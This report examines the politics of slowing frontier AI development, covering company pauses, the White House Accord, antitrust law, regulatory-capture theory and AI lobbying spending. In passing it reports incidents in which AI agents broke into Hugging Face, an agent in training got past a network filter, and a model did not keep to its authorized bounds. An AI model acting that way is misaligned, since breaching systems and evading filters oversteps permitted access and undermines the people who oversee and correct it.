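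Several months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed its wider development and paused work on Astra, its next model. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

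OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

It is hard to say how much was lost through any of this. In Gan's example, a laboratory that arrives two weeks after two evenly matched rivals has a 32.5% chance of the prize instead of 33.3%, while one that arrives a year late has about 17%. By that measure, a two-week pause barely hurts a company's chances, so its willingness to take one is little guide to whether it would take a long one. Shelving a model that was nearly ready for sale was presumably a bigger loss, though OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra, which it had begun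 to release in September.

The July and September pauses also followed incidents, so they do not show that companies will act before harm occurs. GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the premise, because OpenAI stopped it based on test results. Yet a model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, and one that breaks into a customer's systems could bring lawsuits, so Zuckerberg's commercial incentive may be enough to explain the decision. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that behaved well for them but also made a biological attack easier.

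Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would prevent some misuse, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. A developer could also use an unreleased model to build a better one.

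In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

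The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that it sometimes does not. He also suspects that some recruits say whatever they think their new employer wants to hear. His main objection is that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes its rivals to race too, while the safety standard it sets for them is still far too low. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. A race to the top could lead companies to copy precautions that are cheap or help with hiring, but it is less likely to lead them to fall behind on purpose.

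### Why a company would ask for rules

If companies are in a race that they would all prefer to slow, we would expect some to ask the government to slow everyone, and several have. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Three days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a plan with the same aim as an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

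The plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and have the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic adopted this step on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, whereas he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

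In November he proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. These rules would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic could be careful without falling behind. Under the race model, we would expect a company that sincerely wants to slow down to propose such rules.

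A company that wanted to get rid of competitors might ask for the same rules, because any rule with a large fixed cost burdens large companies less than small ones. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, called Amodei's proposal the latest attempt by established Silicon Valley companies to shape regulation in their favor, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

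Another motive is public trust, since a promise of caution may reassure investors and customers. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially in the summer of 2026 to sell shares to the public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone. Companies may also support a moderate rule to head off a harsher one, or a federal law to replace a patchwork of state laws. Wanting a single federal law does not seem to explain Amodei's position, because he opposes broad preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law).

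Zuckerberg did not endorse Amodei's call for a slowdown. Comparing AI to cars, he defended refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe, but not refusing to build better ones. The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said their request for an antitrust exemption was a pretext for a cartel. Meta had its own reasons to oppose a slowdown led by two rivals, who also had their own reasons to want it.

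A speech is usually not enough to tell these motives apart, and one company may have all of them. The details of the rule a company supports are more useful evidence. A company that wants to reduce danger should accept a rule that exempts small developers of weak models and restricts the company itself, such as a cap on the speed of its own research. A company looking for protection would prefer expensive paperwork that applies to everyone. Amodei's list contains both speed limits and audits, so by this test the evidence on Anthropic is mixed.

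### Competition law

Companies could also agree to slow down together, but in the United States the Sherman Act forbids agreements between rivals that restrain trade. A promise to release better products more slowly looks a lot like one. The ban exists for good reason, since drivers would end up with worse cars if carmakers agreed not to improve their engines. The European Commission has fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

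American law allows competitors some cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits instead of condemning the agreement outright. Holland & Knight consider the act only partial protection for AI companies that agree on a pace of development. Official guidelines used to describe some legally safe arrangements between competitors, but the government withdrew them in December 2024. It had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

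Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is to an agreement among AI companies to slow down. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end and is therefore legal. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down. He suggests that if they had agreed on safety procedures that took time, the delay would have been a side effect and easier to defend.

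Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety, and said OpenAI had already been discussing it with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

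Regulators were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said a request for both regulation and an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks.

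That statement would help developers warn one another about a dangerous flaw. It does not clearly cover agreements about when to release a model or how fast to improve it, which are the kind that would slow a race. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the kind of cooperation that matters most in the race model. But officials' suspicion is also reasonable, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether companies have agreed to sell less for safety or for profit.

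A law that set the same limit for every developer would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. If an agreement is the only option, somebody has to check that the companies keep it. Gan points out that when everyone slows down equally, a company that secretly speeds up still improves its odds. Embedded evaluators could detect some of this cheating, which is why Amodei makes them his first step.

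### The White House Accord

The main result of the autumn's debate was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page promise that Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. It describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor should then test the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

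The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It includes no penalties, no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and companies do not have to publish what the auditors find. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor without the public knowing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from stricter requirements.

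Audits could still do some good. The accord's language about models that enter other systems addresses incidents that occurred at three of the signatories. A board that receives a critical written report will also find it harder to claim ignorance later. Amodei thinks the accord supports measures like his embedded evaluators.

The accord's larger gap is its lack of a limit on speed. In Gan's model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25% without such a limit, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%. Without the rule, laboratories lose part of the benefit because safer models make racing less risky, which leads them to put more into capability research. These figures are illustrative and do not measure how well audits work.

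On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to set deadlines. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they would set up their internal controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Anthropic was ahead of this schedule because METR had already examined its internal data and published a partly redacted report.

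The accord will be real evidence against the third premise if a company holds back a profitable model after an auditor objects, while a rival releases a similar one. Auditors are not due until the end of December, so it is too early to know whether any signatory would hold a model back under those conditions.

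## How a concentrated industry shapes regulation

The six companies that signed the White House Accord are few enough to meet in one room and agree on deadlines, which the millions of people an AI accident might harm cannot do. The argument's fourth premise, that the organized interests with the most at stake can block or weaken rules, relies on this difference.

### Five firms and 200 million citizens

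The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. Suppose a rule would cost five firms $200 million each and save 200 million people $10 each. Society would be $1 billion better off, since the savings total $2 billion and the costs $1 billion. But each firm has far more reason to fight the rule than any citizen has to support it.

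A firm that cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points would gain $20 million on average, so it could profitably spend almost that much on lobbying even if the other four firms spent nothing. A citizen whose letter raised the chance by one in a million would gain a thousandth of a cent, much less than the price of a stamp. Most citizens would never hear of the rule, because learning about it would take more than $10 worth of effort.

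If every citizen gave a dollar, they would have $200 million to spend. But each would get the same $10 whether or not she contributed, so a selfish citizen would keep her dollar. The firms have an advantage because they are few, not because they are rich. If the same $1 billion cost fell on 500,000 shops at $2,000 each, a selfish shopkeeper would also leave it to others to contribute.

A larger stake does not solve that problem by itself. Suppose an AI rule would spare each citizen a 1% risk of death, worth about $100,000 to her by Jones's estimate. If a letter supporting the rule raised its chance of passing by one in a million, writing the letter would be worth only ten cents to her.

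Some large groups organize anyway. Olson thought they mostly did so by offering benefits only members could get, such as a trade union's insurance. People also give time and money out of conviction, as in Irreplaceable's campaign against frontier AI development, and a calculation of private gain leaves out this motive. So Olson's reasoning shows that diffuse interests start at a disadvantage, but not that they always lose.

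### What an industry wants from the state

Firms may also want rules. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. In Stigler's account, an industry gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. In return it may get subsidies, fixed prices, rules that hamper substitute products or, most usefully, limits on new competitors.

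Stigler used oil import quotas to explain why an industry might prefer a rule to cash. The quotas cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new company that opened a refinery.

His best evidence came from state limits on truck weight. In the early 1930s every American state had them, and railroads wanted them strict because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. States where railroads made longer hauls, and so faced less competition from trucks, allowed heavier trucks, as did states with many farm trucks. But states with better highways also allowed heavier trucks, as we would expect if officials were trying to protect the roads. Both the public interest and private interests seem to have mattered.

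Stigler found weaker support for his other prediction, that states would license an occupation sooner if it was large and concentrated in cities. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising explanation of regulation, but pointed out serious weaknesses in the theory and its evidence. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese says in ProMarket that Stigler claimed too much, and gives the line about regulation being "acquired by the industry" as his main example.

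In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another economist, offered a less extreme theory. He assumed that politicians want support from both producers and consumers, and showed that they would rarely give either side everything. Suppose a monopoly with no running costs earns its maximum profit of $2,500 by selling 50 units at $50, and would sell one more unit for each dollar cut from the price. If a regulator lowers the price to $45, profit falls by only 1%, to $2,475. The customers' gain, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, rises by 21%, from $1,250 to about $1,513. A politician can therefore please many customers at little cost to the company, which gives her a reason to make at least a small cut.

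By this reasoning, AI companies are more likely to get a weakened safety rule than no rule. A company that hardly minds publishing a safety report may fight hard against a limit on how quickly it can improve its models. A politician can then require the report to please worried voters and drop the limit to please the company.

In a later essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), Peltzman observes that industries have often resisted new regulation, including the consumer laws of the early twentieth century and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once a regulator exists, however, the industry usually has a large say in what it does. The fourth premise is therefore better supported as a claim about weakening rules than as one about preventing them.

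Peltzman also saw how quickly an industry's power can disappear. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to let trucking companies and railroads compete more freely. The House minority leader, Gerald Ford, blocked it because most members of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the truckers were lobbying hard. Four years later, as president, Ford ordered his staff to prepare the same reform. Inflation had made lower prices politically valuable, and the government was covering the losses of a bankrupt railroad. By about 1980 the whole plan was law.

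### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought theories of capture were misguided, and in the late 1970s he sent students to study how regulatory agencies behaved, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He concluded that the politics of a policy depends on who benefits and who bears the burden. The table shows his four types of politics, with examples from Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

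| | A few pay | Many pay a little |
|---|---|---|
| A few gain | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Client politics (river and harbor projects) |
| Many gain a little | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

Olson's collective action problem is worst in client politics, where the few who gain face almost no organized opposition. The oil import quotas Stigler described are an example. In interest-group politics, organized parties fight one another, and the public mostly stays out.

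Safety rules for frontier models are an example of entrepreneurial politics, because they would burden a few developers and make everyone a little safer. Olson's reasoning suggests that such laws should rarely pass. According to Wilson, some pass because a politician, campaigner or journalist makes the public care, often after a scandal or disaster, and gains a reputation by doing so. The break-in at Hugging Face gave politicians such an opportunity.

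A local limit on data centers is closer to interest-group politics, because the company and the neighbors both have a lot at stake. A national ban would spread the benefits more widely, so its supporters would find it harder to organize.

The kind of politics around chip export controls depends on whether the government is tightening or loosening them. Tightening is mostly entrepreneurial politics, because Nvidia loses sales and the public becomes slightly safer. Loosening is client politics, because Nvidia gains and the risk is spread across the country. But some American AI developers benefit when Chinese competitors cannot buy the best chips, so Nvidia may face an organized opponent in either case.

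These placements suggest who is likely to organize. Wilson's scheme cannot predict which side will win, as the University of Utah's *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* warns. People can also change how others see the costs and benefits. For example, an AI company can make a concentrated cost seem diffuse by persuading users that they would lose a useful product.

### Campaign money and access

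Campaign money is the most visible way to influence politicians, and AI companies and their investors used it in the 2026 elections. Its effect is hard to measure. An oil company may give to a senator because she already supports drilling, so her later votes for drilling do not show that the money changed her mind. If the company instead gives to undecided senators, they will still vote for drilling less often than its firm allies, so the contributions may appear useless even if they changed some votes.

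Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, cite a review in which more than three-quarters of the studies were inconclusive or found the opposite of what the theory predicts. To avoid this problem, they ran an experiment to test whether donors get meetings more easily.

CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It approached the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet sponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, agreed to attend a meeting. The group told a randomly selected set of offices that the attendees were donors, and described them to the other offices only as constituents.

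When offices thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, only 2.4% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when told that the visitors were donors. Because the groups of offices differed only by chance, what CREDO told them very probably caused the difference.

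The visitors were not famous or especially rich. Kalla and Broockman argue that big donors must find it even easier to get a hearing. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it or measure whether a meeting changed anyone's vote. An office might also have taken the mention of donations as a sign that CREDO cared a lot about the bill. Access is still valuable, because a busy official who hears from one side will have less time for the other.

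### Expertise and jobs

A company can influence an official by knowing something she does not. For example, a regulator deciding how often developers should test a model for dangerous abilities may have to ask the developers what a test costs and what it can detect. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) explains that regulatory capture need not be corrupt. Officials who work with an industry every day come to rely on its judgment, especially on technical subjects.

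This problem is serious for frontier AI because much of the evidence is inside the companies. They can limit what outsiders see, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. Governments can rely less on the companies by hiring experts, but the people who understand frontier models best can usually earn far more by building them.

Companies also influence officials through jobs. An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid offending it, and one who has just left it may bring its assumptions with her. Former officials can also sell their contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that when a US senator left office, the revenue of a lobbyist who had once worked for that senator fell by 24%. The lobbyist still knew just as much about policy, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

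If regulators were banned from hiring anyone who had worked at an AI company, they would lose many of the people able to check what the companies told them. A waiting period before former officials can lobby their old colleagues would do less harm to recruitment.

### Power without lobbying

Structural power is the influence a firm has because governments depend on its investment, jobs or services. A governor who wants a company to build in her state may drop a rule before anyone from the company complains. Data centers are an example because, in Amodei's account, they tie the government's political interests to the companies' financial interests.

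In *Market Power Is Power*, Gratton and Lee (2026) describe how a firm could deliberately create this power. In their model, the firm chooses a technology before voters make a final decision about regulation. Voters can change the law later, but the firm cannot easily change its technology.

Suppose an AI service does $3 of harm a month to every citizen, and its developer can build it in two ways. The first costs $10 a month per user, or $11 if the law forbids the harm. The second costs $10.50, or $16 if the law forbids the harm. If the developer chooses the first, voters will pass the law, because it prevents $3 of harm and adds only $1 to the cost. The developer will then pay $11.

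If the developer chooses the other technology, the rule would add $5.50 to the developer's cost. Users who expected to pay most of that increase would vote against the rule, and the cost would stay at $10.50. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the technology that is worse with or without the rule. Society then pays $13.50 a month per user, including the harm, when it could have paid $11.

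The strategy works only if most voters use the service, the developer can pass on more than $3 of the extra cost, and no rival can undercut the developer by using the first technology. Gratton and Lee therefore conclude that a firm's political power depends on its market power. They also conclude that limits on lobbying and campaign money would not reduce this kind of influence.

The conditions fit AI only partly. Many Americans use chatbots, but several developers compete for them, and that competition may keep any one developer from choosing an inferior technology for political reasons. Gratton and Lee note that a whole industry could make that choice together through a trade association or a common standard. Their result is a mathematical argument, and they support its relevance mainly with anecdotes, such as Uber's use of its riders.

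### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business wins most often when the public is not watching. He compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians left much of it to managers, who understood it, cared about it and usually got the rules they wanted. But executive pay angered the public, so politicians could gain votes by acting on it.

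His explanation depends on salience, meaning how much voters care about a subject. When few care, an industry's expertise and access give it a lot of influence because no politician gains by opposing the experts. When many care, a politician may lose more by siding with the industry than she could gain from its help. A comparison of four countries cannot rule out every other explanation, but the theory fits Greg Abbott's reversal on data centers in Texas.

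Safety rules for AI models can attract public attention at first and lose it later. A bill may make the news after an accident, but its effect will depend on details few voters will follow, such as which models it covers and who chooses the auditors. The companies that signed the White House Accord, for instance, have far more reason than voters to care about the wording of its minimum internal standards. Peltzman's distinction between creating a rule and operating it leads to the same expectation.

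More public attention would not necessarily produce better rules. It could lead officials to ban what is unpopular rather than what is dangerous, and some regulatory work gets little attention because it is competent and dull. Publishing auditors' reports and drafts of technical standards would let outside experts object without requiring millions of voters to take an interest.

### How much lobbying changes

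The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have limited US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives but never reached a vote in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated how much difference that spending made. They forecast how the bill would change each publicly listed firm's market value, then compared the forecasts with lobbying records. The forecasts let them identify likely winners and losers without relying on the firms' own accounts, as Carbon Brief's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation cost society $60bn, study finds* explains.

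Firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They estimated the expected cost to society of this drop at $60 billion, which implies that they valued the bill at about $460 billion (60 ÷ 0.13). Someone who thought the bill would do more harm than good could accept the 13-point estimate and consider the drop a benefit.

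The estimate relies on a model of how lobbying works, because there is no way to observe how the vote would have gone without lobbyists. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other events that also hurt the bill: the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which cost the Democrats the majority they needed to overcome delaying tactics; President Obama's decision to put health care first; and the rise of the conservative Tea Party movement.

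Veto points, the stages in lawmaking at which one actor can stop a bill, may help explain why the losers did better. Supporters have to get a bill through every stage, so opponents can concentrate on the weakest one. Suppose a bill must pass four stages and has a 70% chance at each, which gives it a 24% chance overall. If opponents halve its chance at one stage, the overall chance falls to 12%. If supporters then made another stage certain, the overall chance would rise only to about 17%.

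Opposition can also depend on how lawmakers design a bill. According to emLab, Meng and Rode found diminishing returns to lobbying, and they suggest that giving free permits to carefully chosen firms would have improved the bill's chances. Lawmakers might similarly offer AI developers something in return for accepting a rule. Ball, for example, proposes protecting companies from some lawsuits if they accept outside oversight. Such bargains can make a good rule possible, but the public gives something up in exchange.

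A single famous bill may not be typical. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues examined 98 issues on which lobbyists worked in Washington around 2000. They reported that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, and that about 60% of the campaigns to change policy failed. Money mattered so little partly because rich organizations often lobbied on both sides.

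This result is evidence against the idea that the richest lobby simply buys the law it wants. It is weaker evidence against the pessimistic argument, because existing policy had a large advantage whoever was paying. Where the United States has no binding rule on frontier models, opponents only need to keep a bill from passing. If Congress did enact a strong rule, the same advantage would make it harder for the industry to get it repealed.

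In their 2014 paper *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. When four in five affluent Americans (those with higher incomes than 90% of people) supported a change, it happened about 45% of the time. When only one in five did, it happened about 18% of the time. Organized groups, especially business groups, also had substantial influence. After accounting for the influence of affluent Americans and organized groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

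Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

The reply weakens the claim that the rich rule, but it does not address the finding about organized groups, which matters more to the fourth premise. Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Polls could therefore show a large majority for AI regulation and no new law might follow, even if no company had bought votes.

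### Rules that keep competitors out

In one account, the industry tries to avoid or soften rules. A rival account, which follows Stigler more closely, holds that large companies want strict rules because their smaller competitors cannot afford them. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but half for one with $40 million. If the law drives the small company out of the market, the large one might gain more than it spends on compliance.

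Peltzman accepts that even useful safety rules can favor larger, established firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his examples. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market.

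Some of the best measurements of how regulation affects digital companies come from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It limits how organizations, small and large, may collect and use personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. They found that a week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. Websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share relative to other suppliers.

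The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. The law's effect on apps seems to have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the loss of about a third of the available apps to the law and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

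Some of this was the purpose of the law. If an app could survive only by taking people's data without proper consent, its disappearance may have been a benefit. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody knows which useful products people failed to invent. The big technology companies had lobbied to weaken the GDPR while European lawmakers were writing it. Their later gains are not evidence that they captured the lawmakers, because a rule can protect large companies that never asked for it.

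Ball replies more broadly that technology firms have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. In *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, the AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye partly agrees. When he asked who was lobbying for lighter rules, the answer was always the largest firms. But he warns that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to those firms for help, and that the resulting rules can protect the firms from competition.

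Ball's generalization has exceptions. Lancieri and Zingales point out that Facebook asked for regulation and that Hewlett-Packard supported stricter environmental rules that would raise its rivals' costs. Ball was also writing in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI and Anthropic called for mandatory rules. Those requests do not settle the question either, because a company that wanted to avoid a dangerous race would make them too.

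Politics sometimes favors smaller firms. Stigler noticed that small companies have more influence over political decisions than over a market, because each has some political weight of its own. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Lawmakers could similarly exempt small AI developers from expensive requirements. This would protect competition without weakening safety much, if small developers could not build the most dangerous models.

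Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects technology-specific laws to help incumbents, because large companies are well organized and will help write them. He prefers general laws that apply to every company, such as those against fraud. But courts usually apply these laws after the harm is done, so the laws offer little protection against a catastrophe that no one could repair.

Ball is more concerned about organized interests outside the AI industry. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may lose work to AI, and some could ask a regulator to slow it down. One proposal he cites would require a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with the profession's work. This rule might prevent mistakes, but it might also raise the price of legal advice for people who cannot afford a lawyer. In Wilson's scheme it would be client politics, because the professionals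 would gain while each client paid a little more. Organized interests could leave a country with strict rules on chatbots that draft wills and weak rules on models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

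## Political spending by the AI industry

By Olson's reasoning, a few companies with a lot at stake will spend heavily to stop rules that would cost them money. AI companies now spend heavily on politics, but some of the money supports candidates who want stricter rules. To judge the fourth premise, that organized interests can block or weaken AI rules, we need to know who spends the money and what it achieves, as well as how much they spend.

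### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. Of the six companies in the table, Meta spends the most, about $19 million in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's spending has grown much faster. It spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and ten times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

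| Lobbying in 2026 ($ million) | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.6 | usually above 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 2.7 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Most of the figures for the first half of the year come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The first-quarter figures for Microsoft and Nvidia come from Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group. Meta's latest figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The last entries for Google and Microsoft are their usual spending levels, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

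Published totals often differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, put combined lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter at about $7.5 million. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax law's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make it hard to compare Nvidia with the others, but they don't explain why two totals for the same three companies differ.

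POGO may also have counted reports from the companies' outside lobbying firms. Infobae gives Nvidia's spending for the year to September as $6.04 million, while Nvidia's three quarterly figures total $4.7 million. If POGO included those firms' reports, it probably counted some payments twice, since a company's own report should already include them. Either way, the three companies' lobbying spending rose from the second quarter to the third, by 23% in POGO's count and 31% in the filings.

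Figures for Google also vary. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) puts second-quarter spending by Alphabet, which owns Google, at $5.3 million, while Axios puts Google's at $3.57 million. Lobbying by Alphabet's other businesses may explain some of the difference.

These sums are small for such large companies. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and had revenue of $51 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Trump administration’s One Big Beautiful Bill Act promises to fill Meta’s coffers*. Meta spent about 11 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue.

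The potential gains from lobbying are much larger than the amounts spent. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites an estimate that US limits on chip exports to China cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales. Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025. Assuming half of those sales would have been profit, the lobbying was worthwhile if it raised the chance of recovering them by one in 5,000. But if more lobbying reliably produced such returns, Nvidia would presumably spend far more. Either additional lobbying has little effect, or the company gets most of its influence in other ways, such as through the government's dependence on its investment.

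Meta spends an exceptional amount on lobbying compared with companies in other industries, but the younger AI companies do not. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry. In the second quarter of that year, the trade association for American record companies spent $1.9 million, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, according to Axios (2025). One of its aims was a law against unauthorized digital replicas of people. Groups concerned with civil rights and AI risk usually spend only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, according to Truthout, an imbalance Olson would expect.

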